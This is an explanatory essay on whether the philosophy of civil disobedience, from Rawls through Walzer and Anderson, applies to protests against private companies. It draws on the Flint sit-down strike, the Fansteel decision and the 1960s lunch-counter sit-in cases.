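# Civil disobedience against private companies

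## What is civil disobedience, and why is its theory about the state?

Civil disobedience is a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law meant to change laws, policies or practices. Standard examples are Gandhi's Salt March against British rule in India and the sit-ins by Black students at whites-only lunch counters in the American South. Protesters usually act openly and let the police arrest them, whereas ordinary offenders prefer to go unnoticed.

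Protesters also use civil disobedience against private companies. They occupy a factory, block a gate or refuse to leave a lobby in the hope of changing what the company does. In 2025 and 2026, some of them did this at firms that develop artificial intelligence, including OpenAI. But the standard philosophical theory is about a citizen who breaks the law to protest against a law or government policy, hoping that other citizens will put the matter right. How much of the theory applies to companies depends on which parts of it need a government.

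### Rawls's definition

In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, the American philosopher John Rawls defines civil disobedience as an act "contrary to law" that is "public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political" and that people normally commit to change a law or government policy. He first published this account in 1969 and developed it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Most of the later debate starts from his definition, and the legal philosopher A. John Simmons observes in *Disobedience and Its Objects* (2010) that Rawls largely set the terms for later writers.

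"Contrary to law" means that the protesters believe the act is illegal and would still oppose the statute if the courts upheld it. Someone who breaks a law only to get a test case, and will give way if the judge disagrees, is doing something milder. "Public" means in the open and with fair notice. Rawls compares the act to a speech in a public forum, and concludes that it must be nonviolent because an act likely to injure people does not work as a way of addressing them. He adds that interfering with other people's civil liberties also tends to obscure the message. "Conscientious" means sincere and serious, but not necessarily selfless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, many of the most famous disobedients, including Rosa Parks and Martin Luther King, belonged to the groups whose rights they championed.

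Civil disobedience is political in two ways. The protesters address the majority that holds political power, and they justify the act by the principles of justice behind the constitution. Religious doctrine or private morality may agree with those principles but cannot replace them, and group interest alone cannot justify the act. The protesters also aim to change what the government does.

People who sit down in a corporate lobby to protest against the company can meet Rawls's conditions of acting illegally, openly, peacefully and sincerely. They fall outside his definition because they aim to change the company's conduct rather than law or government policy. They also miss part of what he means by "political", since the act must address the majority and a board of directors is not the majority. So the definition is only partly about the state, but the problem Rawls wanted to solve with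 it is entirely about the state.

### A nearly just democracy and its majority

That problem arises in what Rawls calls a nearly just society, a constitutional democracy whose main institutions are mostly fair but which still contains some serious injustices. Its citizens have a duty to comply with the laws an elected majority passes, including some bad ones, and also a duty to oppose injustice. Civil disobedience is hard to justify, and philosophically interesting, because these duties conflict, and Rawls describes the question as one about the nature and limits of majority rule. He sees no difficulty under a tyranny, where nonviolent opposition hardly needs a defence. William Scheuerman's *Civil disobedience in the shadows of postnationalization and privatization* (2016) traces this framing to postwar assumptions about the state that Rawls left largely unstated.

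A nearly just society also gives civil disobedience an audience, because its citizens share a conception of justice, or at least hold conceptions that lead them to the same verdict on the case at hand. By breaking the law openly, a minority forces the majority to consider whether it wants to treat fellow citizens this way. Rawls does not expect a mass conversion. It may be enough that the majority is unwilling to suppress the protesters and punish them as harshly as the law allows. He names the electorate as the final court of appeal, above the legislature and the highest judges.

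Within this setting he sets three conditions, all presumptions that an unusual case might override. The first is that the injustice should be substantial and clear. He has in mind violations of equal basic liberties, such as denying a minority the vote or the right to own property, and blatant denials of fair opportunity. Economic injustice mostly does not qualify, because detecting it requires contested theory, a mass of statistics and "shrewd judgment and plain hunch", and the protesters cannot easily convince others of their good faith. He would leave such disputes to ordinary politics.

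If this condition stands, it excludes many protests against companies, whether or not companies are proper targets. A company that refuses to serve Black customers commits the kind of wrong Rawls meant. A company that pays badly, or sells something its critics consider dangerous, usually does not, since reasonable people will disagree about the facts. Ronald Dworkin, another liberal theorist, drew a similar line and argued that protest against nuclear weapons was unjustifiable insofar as it rested on judgments of policy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Goodin replied that the line between justice and policy is flimsy, and that disobedients should pursue the common good on questions such as climate. Goodin seems right. A policy that exposes people to grave harm can wrong them even when its effects are uncertain, though the uncertainty makes it harder for protesters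 to show that they are right.

Protesters should also have first tried legal means in good faith and failed. Rawls asks for evidence that the majority is immovable or apathetic. He does not ask protesters to exhaust legal means, which is impossible because they can always give another speech.

The last condition concerns other protesters. If one group may disobey, so may every group with an equally strong case, and if all of them act at once, respect for the law may break down and the public may lose track of who is asking for what. Rawls therefore wants aggrieved minorities to coordinate, though he doubts the problem will arise often. Critics answer that one group's case should not depend on whether others will cooperate.

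### Breaking one law to protest against another

Civil disobedience is direct when protesters break the law they oppose, as Rosa Parks did when she refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama. It is indirect when they break a law they do not object to in order to make their point, as when protesters against a war trespass by staging a sit-in at a government building. Rawls accepts both because breaking the opposed law is not always practical. Nobody should commit treason to protest against a harsh treason law, and most citizens have no way to disobey a government's foreign policy directly.

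The same is true of nearly everything a company does, at least for outsiders, the people who are affected by its conduct but not subject to its rules. A decision to build a plant or release a product does not require them to do anything, so they have no order to refuse. If they want to break a law in protest, it will almost always be some other law.

Rawls expects civil disobedients, whichever law they break, to show fidelity to law, meaning respect for the legal system as a whole. They show it by acting openly and without violence and by accepting the legal consequences. They need not admit that they deserve punishment, and they may contest the charge in court. Accepting the consequences helps show that they are sincere, since anyone can claim to act from conscience but proving it takes some sacrifice. Many writers doubt that this behaviour and respect for the legal system go together. An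 earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* gives the counterexample of Gandhi, who went willingly to jail without feeling any loyalty to the legal system that put him there. Rawls's idea applies rather well to protests against companies, because the fidelity is owed to the legal system rather than to the company. Someone who occupies a lobby and waits for the police can defy the managers completely and still respect the courts.

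Obstruction is harder to fit into the theory. Rawls separates civil disobedience from militant action. Militants have given up on the majority's sense of justice and try to force a change, often while evading punishment. More recently, David Lefkowitz and Kimberley Brownlee have held that civil disobedients may persuade but not coerce, where coercing means interfering with people's choices to make them do what they otherwise would not. Martin Luther King, by contrast, concluded after the Montgomery bus boycott that appeals to conscience were insufficient without disruption, and he wanted enough pressure to make his opponents negotiate.

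The political philosopher Robin Celikates argues in Critical Legal Thinking's *Civil Disobedience* (2012) that a protest without real confrontation, such as a blockade or occupation, becomes a plea to the conscience of the powerful and loses its symbolic force as well. But he thinks militants are wrong to believe they can beat "the system" in the street, because even a blockade works largely through what it dramatises. This is convincing about governments but may underrate what a blockade can do to a company. Surrounding a ministry rarely stops a law from working, but blocking a factory's gate does stop production, so protesters there can go from making a point to getting their way by force without changing their tactics.

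### A poll tax and a chained door

For years the American writer Henry David Thoreau refused to pay his state poll tax, in protest against slavery, the extermination of Native Americans and the war with Mexico. In 1846 a constable in Concord, Massachusetts, asked him to pay what he owed and took him to jail when he refused again. Thoreau defended himself in a public lecture two years later, and in 1866, after his death, the published version appeared under the title "Civil Disobedience".

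Thoreau broke a tax law. It is unclear whether this was direct or indirect disobedience, since withholding tax from a government at war also withholds a little of the war's funding. He was protesting decisions of the state and federal governments, which both claimed to act for the citizens of Concord, and he urged those citizens to withdraw their cooperation too. The burden fell on him and, in a small way, on the treasury. Rawls classifies Thoreau's act as conscientious refusal, the category for people who decline an order without appealing to the majority, but Thoreau's lecture makes that classification doubtful.

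A protester might chain a company's doors shut because its managers have decided to build a product that the protester thinks is dangerous. The protester breaks the law of trespass, and perhaps a law against obstruction, but objects to neither. A legislature made those laws, while the company's managers made the decision being protested. In Rawls's cases of indirect disobedience, where people might break a traffic rule to protest against foreign policy, public authorities make both the rule and the policy, and voters who change their minds can change the policy. Voters cannot remove a company's product in this way and can at most press their representatives to restrict it.

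It is also less obvious whom the protester wants to reach with the chain. It may be the managers, the engineers stuck on the pavement, the shareholders, or officials who could regulate the product, and the act alone doesn't show which.

Civil disobedience against a company also harms more people. The protester risks arrest, as Thoreau did, but the company loses working hours, and so do receptionists, cleaners and delivery drivers who had no say in the product. Rawls admits that his conditions still need some allowance for injury to innocent third parties, but he does not work it out. This omission matters little if the police cut a protester's chain after twenty minutes, but it matters more if the chain holds for a week. By then the protest looks more like an attempt to stop the work than to communicate with anybody.

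### Definitions that let companies in

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz was more permissive than Rawls about violence. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his definition of civil disobedience excluded breaches of law that protest against the decisions of private agents such as trade unions, banks and private universities. Excluding an act from the definition doesn't mean condemning it. Rawls says that other kinds of dissent can be justifiable, and he mentions in a note the historian Howard Zinn's much wider definition, "the deliberate, discriminate violation of law for a vital social purpose", which chaining a door could easily meet.

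Still, Celikates points out in Critical Legal Thinking that the label "civil disobedience" gives protesters some of the legitimacy of a long tradition of emancipation, and that states fight over the term for that reason. In Austria the authorities set up a special unit against radical animal-rights activists and charged them with forming a criminal organisation.

Brownlee mainly requires that civil disobedience be a sincere breach of law that communicates a message. She allows private targets because disobedience against a private decision can express a larger challenge to the legal system that permits it. This argument is plausible when the protester wants the law changed, but it fits less well when the protester accepts the law and objects to how the company behaves within it. Since the law permits almost everything that companies do, the argument also needs some limit, or any private quarrel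 could count as a challenge to the legal system.

Celikates defines civil disobedience as an intentionally unlawful and principled collective protest with the political aim of changing laws, policies or institutions. He deliberately leaves open whether its target must be the state, whether it must be nonviolent and whether the protesters must accept punishment. Those questions matter when judging whether a given act is justifiable. The word "collective" makes this loose definition stricter than Rawls's in one respect, since it seems to exclude people who protest alone, perhaps including Thoreau.

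Recent theory has mostly moved toward a wider definition of civil disobedience that includes private targets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry lists banks, health insurers, laboratories and factory farms among the targets that scholars, including Michael Walzer, consider justifiable. But the list does not explain what would make a target justifiable, and a wider definition does not remove the differences between a company and a government.

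Protest against a company differs from protest against a government in these three ways. First, a government holds its buildings for the public, protesters included, while a company's premises belong to private owners, whose rights trespass law exists to protect. Second, nobody elected the company's managers to decide for the public, so a protester who opposes their decision does not set aside the result of a vote, although the trespass law that the protester breaks has the backing of an elected legislature. Third, the protester addresses a different audience. Rawls's protester appeals to a majority that shares a conception of justice and has the power to act on it. A company's staff and shareholders may hold the same convictions as citizens, but they also depend on the company for wages or returns, and most of them have little power over the decision.

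## Has civil disobedience been aimed at companies before?

Americans were occupying company property a generation before Rawls wrote about civil disobedience. According to William Scheuerman's *From Labor Sit-Downs to Civil Rights Sit-Ins* (2024), workers staged 583 sit-down strikes lasting a day or more between 1936 and 1939. They stopped work but stayed inside the plant, so that the employer could neither use the machines nor bring in replacements. In similar-looking protests in 1960, Black students across the South sat at lunch counters in shops that refused to serve them and stayed when the manager told them to leave. The Supreme Court condemned the strikers but mostly sided with the students, and this contrast may have affected what philosophers later counted as civil disobedience.

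### The occupation at Flint

In 1936 General Motors was the largest manufacturer in the world, and it did not bargain with unions. The Wagner Act of 1935 had given workers a legal right to organise and bargain collectively, with a National Labor Relations Board to enforce it, but the car makers ignored it because they expected the Supreme Court to strike it down. GM paid detective agencies nearly $1 million between 1934 and mid-1936 to find and get rid of union sympathisers, according to American Heritage's *Shut the Goddam Plant!*. In June 1936 the United Automobile Workers (UAW) had 150 paid-up members among GM's more than 47,000 workers in Flint, Michigan.

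Conditions had been worse at the start of the Depression, but workers did not occupy plants then. Murray and Schwartz (2015), in *Moral Economy, Structural Leverage, and Organizational Efficacy*, argue that workers acted later because they felt GM had broken a bargain. By 1936, GM's profits had nearly recovered, but workers' yearly incomes had not, and the assembly lines were running faster than ever. The average GM worker earned about $200 a year less than a federal agency estimated a family of four in Flint needed.

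On 30 December 1936, workers at General Motors' Fisher Body Number One plant heard that the company was loading the dies for its body presses into railway cars, apparently to move them somewhere safer from strikes. After their dinner break, they did not start the machines. Other workers occupied the smaller Fisher Body Number Two plant the same night. Closing these two plants, along with one in Cleveland that strikers had shut two days earlier, could halt about three-quarters of GM's passenger-car production.

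The workers stayed inside for practical reasons. In 1930 police had ridden down pickets outside Fisher One and the company had fired the leaders. Inside, the expensive machinery around them discouraged an assault. The strikers elected committees to run food, sanitation and defence, and they expelled anyone who brought in guns or liquor or sabotaged company property. They never tried to make cars for themselves. One of them told a reporter that they did not want to keep the plants, only to make sure nobody took their jobs. But they also set up production lines for blackjacks and billy clubs, so the occupation, though disciplined, was not nonviolent in Gandhi's sense.

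GM's lawyers found that no Michigan statute forbade employees to occupy their workplace peacefully. Trespass law was also hard to apply, because the company had invited the workers in. So GM asked for an injunction ordering the workers to leave, and a judge granted it on 2 January. Three days later the union disclosed that the judge owned GM shares worth almost $220,000, and the order was not enforced.

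The worst violence came on 11 January. GM cut off the heat at Fisher Two when it was around sixteen degrees Fahrenheit outside, and guards turned away the strikers' evening meal. When a squad of strikers took over the main gate, police attacked with tear gas, and the strikers drove them back with fire hoses, bottles and steel door hinges. The police then opened fire. Thirteen people on the union side were shot, and eleven of the attackers were hurt.

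Frank Murphy, who had become governor of Michigan ten days earlier with strong support from labour, sent in the National Guard. He thought the occupation violated property rights, but he supported unions, and he used the troops to keep the peace while he pressed both sides to negotiate. A truce collapsed when GM invited a rival group of citizens and workers to the talks. On 1 February the strikers staged a noisy diversion at one Chevrolet plant and captured another, which made all of Chevrolet's engines. The next day a second judge, Paul Gadola, ordered them to leave the Fisher plants within twenty-four hours or face a $15 million fine. The union's lawyers had argued that a court should not help a company that was violating the Wagner Act. Gadola replied that one wrong did not excuse another. The strikers stayed, and although the law may have been in doubt before, they were now openly defying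 a court.

Murphy did not enforce the order, and said he was not going down in history as "Bloody Murphy". GM, which had produced 151 cars in the first ten days of February, settled on the 11th. The union gave up the plants. The company took the strikers back without penalty and agreed to deal with no other workers' organisation for six months at the seventeen plants that had gone on strike. Murray and Schwartz put the UAW's membership at 20,000 when the strike began and 400,000 by the end of 1937.

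This is hard to describe as an appeal to the majority's sense of justice. A Gallup poll at the end of January found 53 per cent for the company and 47 for the strikers, and the company gave in because it could not make cars. But public opinion limited what anyone could do to the strikers. According to American Heritage, *Business Week* wrote that people thought it was wrong for the men to stay but also wrong for the company to throw them out. If the public had been more hostile to the union, the governor might have cleared the plants, and then the lost production would have mattered less.

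### What the Supreme Court said about sit-downs

A few days after the Flint settlement, about 95 workers occupied two buildings at Fansteel, a small maker of rare-metal products in North Chicago. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Labor Relations Board v. Fansteel Metallurgical Corporation* (1939), the company had hired a spy inside the union, made the union's president work in a room next to the superintendent's office to keep him away from the other workers, and tried to set up a union it could control. By 17 February 1937 the independent union had signed up 155 of the 229 workers it wanted to represent, but the superintendent still refused to bargain.

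The occupation began that afternoon. In the evening the company's lawyer went to the buildings with police officials and announced that everyone inside was fired. The workers ignored a court order, fought off the sheriff, and held out until 26 February, when a larger force of deputies drove them out. Most of them later paid fines and served jail sentences for violating the injunction.

Fansteel had provoked the strike by illegally refusing to deal with a union that had a majority. The Labor Board ordered the company to bargain with the union and give the strikers their jobs back. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, writing for the majority of the U.S. Supreme Court, accepted that Fansteel had broken the Wagner Act, but he called the occupation "a high-handed proceeding without shadow of legal right" and held that an employer could fire people for it. In his view, the Act protected the right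 to quit work in a lawful strike but did not protect workers who seized a building. The Court applied the same reasoning to workers who had only helped the occupiers. It also cancelled the order to bargain, because after the dismissals nobody could assume that most employees still wanted the union.

Justice Stanley Reed, joined by Hugo Black, dissented on this point. He accepted that the police and the courts could punish the occupation, but denied that the employer could also fire the strikers while the dispute caused by its own violations was still going on. Otherwise, he warned, any misconduct "from nose-thumbing to sabotage" would give employers an excuse to fire strikers. Smith (1939), in *From Nose-Thumbing to Sabotage*, a law review comment from the month after the ruling, thought the danger was smaller because an employer would still have to convince a court that it had an independent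 and adequate reason. But Smith conceded that "adequate" left judges a good deal of latitude.

Reed's distinction matters for the theory of civil disobedience because Rawls's protester accepts punishment from a court, under rules that limit the penalty. An employee who occupies a factory and submits to arrest also faces dismissal by the company they are protesting against, and after Fansteel no public body would ordinarily reverse the dismissal.

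*Time* reported that the Fansteel ruling had ended the sit-down for good. The case only settled whether a company had to take sit-downers back, as several lower courts had already held the tactic illegal. Historians disagree about how much the decision changed. *American Heritage* describes the sit-down as long out of fashion by 1939. The public had lost patience as strikes spread to garbage collectors and pie bakers, and after April 1937, when the Supreme Court upheld the Wagner Act, workers had a legal way to force employers to bargain. Scheuerman puts more weight on Fansteel, which exposed any later sit-downer to dismissal as well as prosecution. The first account fits the dates of the wave's end better, but Scheuerman's better explains why sit-downs never came back.

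### Customers charged with trespass

On 1 February 1960, four Black college students asked for service at the whites-only lunch counter of a Woolworth's shop in Greensboro, North Carolina, and stayed when the staff refused. About seven thousand people then took part in similar sit-ins in more than a hundred places. Most were students. They had learned to put up with abuse without hitting back, and they did not resist arrest. Many refused bail and stayed in jail.

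Both the strikers and the students occupied private property to change how a business behaved. But the students were customers, so the shop could not fire them. It could only ask them to leave and call the police, who often charged them with trespass. This made the sit-ins a little hard to classify as direct or indirect disobedience. The students did not object to trespass law in general, but they did object to its use to enforce segregation, which was how the police were using it when they arrested them.

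The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), the civil rights movement's main team of lawyers, did most of the legal work. Some convictions were fairly easy to attack, because local authorities had used vague statutes or charged quiet students with disturbing the peace. Trespass convictions were harder. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny people the equal protection of the laws, but under the doctrine of state action it binds private parties such as Woolworth's only where government is sufficiently involved. On the ordinary view, a shopkeeper could turn away anyone for any reason, and a customer who stayed was trespassing. Scheuerman thinks these property questions were one reason Thurgood Marshall, who then led the LDF, hesitated to take the students' cases.

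The lawyers answered that the state was involved. LDF's *Peterson v. City of Greenville, South Carolina Brief for Petitioners* gave the Supreme Court three versions of this argument. The safest was that a city ordinance required restaurants to separate the races, so the manager who sent Black customers away was carrying out the city's decision. The second was that the state's police and courts could not enforce a shop's segregation if it came from a statewide custom that the state had fostered. The boldest was that if police arrest a customer and a judge sends that customer to prison because a shop excludes Black people, the state is enforcing racial discrimination, regardless of who decided to discriminate.

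The LDF made the bold argument again in its *Avent v. North Carolina Brief for Petitioners*, against a state whose highest court had spoken of a legal right to discriminate. The argument had some support in *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), in which the Supreme Court stopped state courts from enforcing private agreements not to sell houses to Black buyers. But it may apply too broadly. If a householder asked the police to remove a dinner guest because of the guest's race, the police would be enforcing private prejudice there too, and few people want the Constitution to govern whom people host at home. A lawyer can reply that a shop invites the public in and a home does not. That reply seems sound to me, but it changes the argument by making the shop's openness to the public decisive and the role of the police secondary.

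In August 1960, ten young Black people sat down at the lunch counter of a Kress shop in Greenville. The manager said he asked them to leave because of local custom and a city ordinance requiring segregation. A city court sentenced each of them to a $100 fine or thirty days in jail. In *Peterson v. Greenville* (1963), the Supreme Court reversed the convictions on narrow equal protection grounds. It held that because the city had ordered segregation, it made no difference whether the manager would have chosen it anyway.

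New Orleans had no ordinance requiring segregated restaurants, but its mayor and police superintendent had announced that the city would not permit sit-ins. In *Lombard v. Louisiana* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court treated those announcements as equivalent to an ordinance. In *Robinson v. Florida* (1964), it relied on health regulations that required restaurants to provide segregated toilets. The state's part in the exclusion shrank with each case, and the Court would eventually have to deal with an owner who had acted alone.

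*Bell v. Maryland* (1964) arose from a sit-in at a Baltimore restaurant, for which a Maryland court convicted twelve Black students of trespass. No law had required the owner to segregate. After the convictions, Maryland and Baltimore made it illegal for restaurants to refuse customers because of race, so the majority sent the case back to the state courts to consider the effect of those laws, without deciding the constitutional question. The six justices who addressed that question split evenly. Justice Black and two colleagues would have upheld the convictions. Black thought that the Fourteenth Amendment did not force an owner to serve anyone, and that even a bigoted owner was entitled to call the police.

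Scheuerman finds this surprising because Black had sided with the strikers in Fansteel, but the two positions are compatible. The dissent Black joined in 1939 objected only to the strikers losing their jobs and left the punishment of trespassers entirely to the criminal courts.

Most of the sit-in cases involved corporations, and William Douglas, who took the other side in *Bell*, asked whether the law was supposed to protect the personal prejudice of the shareholders, the directors or the manager. In his view, the restaurant had excluded Black customers because it expected to make more money that way. This weakens the comparison with the dinner party, though a family that owned its own café could still have drawn it.

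Ten days after *Bell*, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 became law. Title II prohibited racial discrimination in restaurants, hotels and other businesses serving the public. Congress relied largely on its power over interstate commerce, so the Act did not depend on treating a lunch counter as part of the state. That December, in *Hamm v. Rock Hill* (1964), the Supreme Court voted five to four to throw out the trespass convictions of students in South Carolina and Arkansas, which dated from before the Act and were still under appeal. It held that Congress had now protected what the students had done and had forbidden anyone to punish people for it. The dissenters saw no sign that Congress had meant to cancel past convictions.

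The students never obtained a ruling that the Constitution required private shops to serve them. They won nearly all their cases on narrower grounds, and then got a statute. The state-action argument had helped them by turning a dispute with a shop into a dispute with a government. Someone who occupies a company's lobby because of what the company sells would have trouble using that argument, since the police who clear the lobby are not enforcing a policy that would be unconstitutional if the state adopted it.

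### Did liberal theory leave the strikers out?

The sit-ins drew partly on the sit-down strikes. A. J. Muste, who led the Fellowship of Reconciliation, a Christian pacifist group, recommended the tactic to his colleagues in 1937, although the strikers' casual attitude to nonviolence bothered him. Activists from his circle founded the Congress of Racial Equality, combined the tactic with Gandhi's methods, and used it in 1943 against a Chicago restaurant that regularly refused Black customers. Some of them later trained the student protesters of 1960. Martin Luther King told the UAW's convention in 1961 that the students were proudly borrowing the union's techniques. It is less clear whether the four students who began the Greensboro sit-in had the Flint strike in mind.

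Scheuerman argues that the sit-ins' descent from the sit-down strikes of the 1930s was a liability in 1960. Former president Harry Truman compared the sit-ins to the supposedly communist sit-downs, and segregationist groups wrote of "seditious sit-downs", which allowed them to pose as defenders of private property. Sympathisers advised the students to say "sit-in" instead. Lawyers for southern states and cities repeatedly cited Fansteel. Alabama's lawyers told the Supreme Court that no better parallel existed, and Greenville's lawyers called the Kress sit-in a show of force rather than reason.

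The LDF responded by distinguishing the sit-ins from the sit-down strikes. Its lawyers conceded that the two might be similar, but said that such demonstrations took many forms. They presented the sit-ins as peaceful expression in support of equal civil rights, and as a familiar way of addressing public opinion. The labour cases they cited protected workers who organised peacefully. They also insisted that the students took away no essential property right.

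Rawls's theory, with its comparison to public speech and its preference for basic liberties over economic complaints, looks a lot like this. Other critics, including David Lyons, have accused him of sanitising the civil rights movement. Scheuerman replies that some of the movement's own activists and lawyers had already done so, for good tactical reasons, and that Rawls gave their strategy a philosophical form. As a result, economic protest dropped out of the theory. King did not accept the exclusion of economic issues. In 1968 he told a public employees' union that an integrated lunch counter was not much use to a man who could not afford a hamburger.

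Rawls's account does resemble the LDF's, but the case for influence is mostly circumstantial. It rests on the fact, which Scheuerman takes from the historian Katrina Forrester, that liberal philosophers of the time followed the Supreme Court closely. Scheuerman concedes that there is no evidence Rawls knew or cared about the sit-downs, and Rawls's own reason for setting economic questions aside comes from the structure of his theory and can be explained without the LDF. Rawls also departs from the lawyers on an important point, since they usually argued that the students had broken no valid law, while his protesters knowingly break one.

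The economic restriction may also explain less than Scheuerman thinks. GM's workers wanted better pay and a slower line, and Rawls would have left those complaints to ordinary politics. But they also complained that the company spied on them and fired them for joining a union, in breach of a federal statute. Freedom of association is close to the liberties Rawls wanted to protect, and the violation was easy to see without statistics. The Flint strikers might have satisfied his first condition on that complaint. They would still not have met his definition of civil disobedience, because they fought the police with door hinges and meant to keep the factories closed until GM gave way.

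Erin Pineda's *Seeing Like an Activist* (2021) criticises the liberal account from another direction. She argues that theorists like Rawls viewed the civil rights movement from the position of a state whose basic legitimacy they assumed, while many activists saw themselves as part of a worldwide struggle against colonial rule and white supremacy. She interprets students' choice of jail over bail as a way of overcoming their fear of the authorities and refusing to cooperate with them, not as fidelity to law. Scheuerman thinks she overlooks the labour movement, and that critics in general underrate how often activists appealed to the Constitution, as King constantly did.

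Scheuerman and Pineda rely partly on evidence about different people. Scheuerman relies heavily on legal briefs, which are a poor guide to what the students jailed in Nashville believed because lawyers write them to win. The students' refusal of bail supports Pineda, since the NAACP had at first advised them to pay it, go home and leave the rest to the courts. On the other hand, the students accepted the LDF's help, and many of them were angry that officials had not carried out *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. People can want a constitution enforced without believing that their society is nearly just.

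Rawls's account of the students' protests also leaves out the company, an omission that Scheuerman mentions only in passing. In unpublished remarks that Scheuerman quotes, Rawls says the students aimed to "have the higher agencies correct the local ordinances". This is a fair description of Greenville but not of Baltimore, where the students were protesting on a restaurant's premises against the restaurant's own rule. Michael Walzer, a colleague of Rawls's at Harvard, brought companies back into the discussion in 1969, when he returned to the Flint strike and treated General Motors as an authority that people could disobey.

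## Does a company have authority that can be disobeyed?

To disobey is to refuse an order from somebody who claims a right to give it. Someone who trespasses in a company's lobby disobeys the law, but it is less clear that they disobey the company. In his 1969 essay "Civil Disobedience and Corporate Authority", Walzer returned to the Flint sit-down strike and argued that people can disobey a company in the full political sense. He included the essay in his 1970 book *Obligations*. His argument applies to a university almost as well as to a car maker, and The Harvard Crimson's review of the book connected the essay with a strike at Harvard in April 1969, during which Walzer led the faculty's "liberal caucus".

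### Walzer's argument

Walzer starts by observing that companies do things that governments do. They make rules, appoint people to enforce them and punish anyone who breaks them. They also collect taxes for the state and maintain standards it sets, and the police and courts will usually back their orders if somebody resists. GM's foremen and spies had more control over a worker's day than any official in Michigan, and the workers could not vote them out. So a citizen of a democracy could spend most waking hours under undemocratic rule.

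The usual defence of this arrangement is that the workers agreed to it. Walzer had to take that defence seriously because he was a consent theorist himself. According to Reiner (2011), in *Political Thought and Political Action*, he believed that people acquire political obligations through what they actually do, not through silence or through agreements they would have made in some imagined situation. Taking a job is something a person does, but Walzer's answer is that it creates only a limited obligation. A man who goes to work on an assembly line has agreed to do the work, but not to obey every order the company may later give him, such as an order to stay out of a union. An employee agrees once, usually to terms the company wrote, whereas citizens of a democracy can keep taking part in decisions after they join.

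Horowitz (1970), in *Obligations*, a law review article about Walzer's book, complained that Walzer never makes clear what a person has consented to or whether the person can withdraw that consent. This is awkward for Walzer here because an employment contract is a much plainer act of consent than anything most citizens do. He needs to explain why the contract binds people so little and citizenship binds them so much.

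Part of his reason is that a company gives its members far less than a state does. A democratic state protects its citizens' lives and rights, gives them a share in governing, and cannot normally expel them. A company pays wages for as long as it wants the work. If obligations depend partly on what people receive as members, employees owe the company much less than they owe the state, and its managers cannot expect the loyalty that a legislature may claim.

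Employees keep their rights as citizens at work, so when they break a company rule, they can appeal to the state against their managers. The Flint strikers could do this directly because the Wagner Act gave them a right to organise that GM was denying them. A worker who ignores a foreman or wears a union badge against orders is defying the company, but may not have broken any law.

For Walzer, civil disobedience begins when state officials reject the workers' appeal and enforce the company's rules. A judge orders the workers out, or the police arrive, and the workers stay. At Flint this happened at the latest on 2 February 1937, when Judge Gadola issued his injunction. On this account, officials help to decide whether the workers are committing civil disobedience, which is slightly odd. If the governor and the courts had ordered GM to bargain instead, the strikers would have been defying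 only their employer by the same action. But this feature also explains something that Rawls's definition leaves out, which is that the strikers did not set out to break a law and many of them thought they were upholding it.

### A revolution inside the company

Walzer described the sit-down as revolutionary within the company but not against the democratic state. It aimed to replace the way the plant was governed with one that gave workers a say. *From Labor Sit-Downs to Civil Rights Sit-Ins* quotes him as saying that the strikers challenged "only those corporate authorities that the state (sometimes) protects". They kept paying taxes and voting, and they wanted the state to enforce its own statute.

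Rawls's theory of civil disobedience covers only acts against "legitimately established democratic authority." If General Motors was a government, it was an undemocratic one, and its workers had as much reason to resist it as people living under an autocrat. Yet GM was inside a democracy, which had granted the company its legal powers and could take them away. Walzer therefore allows workers to be more militant toward the company than Rawls allows citizens to be toward the state, but still expects the workers to respect the state.

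He does not allow them unlimited force. In Scheuerman's reconstruction, the strikers' action counted as civil because they met five conditions:

- They made a persuasive case that conditions at work were oppressive.
- They showed, through proposals for reorganising how decisions were made, that their aims were democratic.
- They had exhausted the formal channels.
- They kept coercion to a minimum, and their violence was mostly defensive and a response to oppression that was "palpable and severe".
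- They repeatedly offered to negotiate.

Some of this is close to Rawls, who also asks protesters to try legal means first. Pineda groups Walzer with the liberals she criticises. The demand for democratic aims is different because it applies to what the protesters want to build. It would exclude workers who seized a plant to keep out Black colleagues, however peacefully they behaved.

The argument is weakest on coercion. Walzer accepts that stopping production is coercive. But the strikers at Flint also fought the police, who were officers of the state that the strikers were supposedly leaving alone. Walzer can say that police who attack strikers on an employer's behalf are acting as the company's guards, which fairly describes the fight at Fisher Two. This is harder to say of deputies carrying out a judge's order. If workers may resist the deputies whenever the order favours the company,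 the state has lost much of the authority that Walzer says the strikers respected.

Howard Zinn's reply to Walzer in Dissent, *More on Civil Disobedience*, agreed with him in loosening the traditional definition to cover mildly coercive acts and limited resistance to the police. Zinn's definition was much wider, and the Flint strike would have met it without any theory of corporate authority. His approach is simpler and avoids the problem about the police. But it treats the company's power over its workers as just one social evil among others, so it cannot explain why the workers in particular had a claim to sit down in the plant. Walzer's account can explain this, because the workers were the people GM governed.

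### Could the workers simply leave?

Most people are born into a state and would find it hard to leave, but employees choose their company and can resign and work somewhere else if they dislike its rules. It therefore seems strange to call a company a government or to compare its workers with the subjects of a dictator.

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives the best-known answer in *Private Government*, where she says that most American workers live under something like a communist dictatorship. In her comparison, the government assigns almost everybody a superior whom they can neither elect nor remove, and orders can change without notice. The government owns the means of production, pays more to people who follow orders well, and controls communications, so it can persuade many of its subjects that the system is good. In the United States, employers can often punish workers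 for what they do outside work, including political activity, and most workers have no union to protect them.

A government is private, in Anderson's sense, when the people it governs have no say in how it runs and no standing to demand that it consider their interests. A state can therefore be a private government, as when a monarchy treats public business as the king's own affair. Anderson thinks that private government deserves "at least as much critical scrutiny as we pay to the democratic state", and that it received plenty of scrutiny between the Industrial Revolution and the New Deal. Walzer's essay is a late example of that older debate.

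Anderson replies to the point about leaving that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. Freedom to leave makes a regime easier to escape but does not change how it treats the people who stay. Most workers who resign also have to find another employer, who will probably claim much the same powers. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in the 1980s that leaving a job can mean losing so much that belonging to a company is hardly more voluntary than citizenship of a town.

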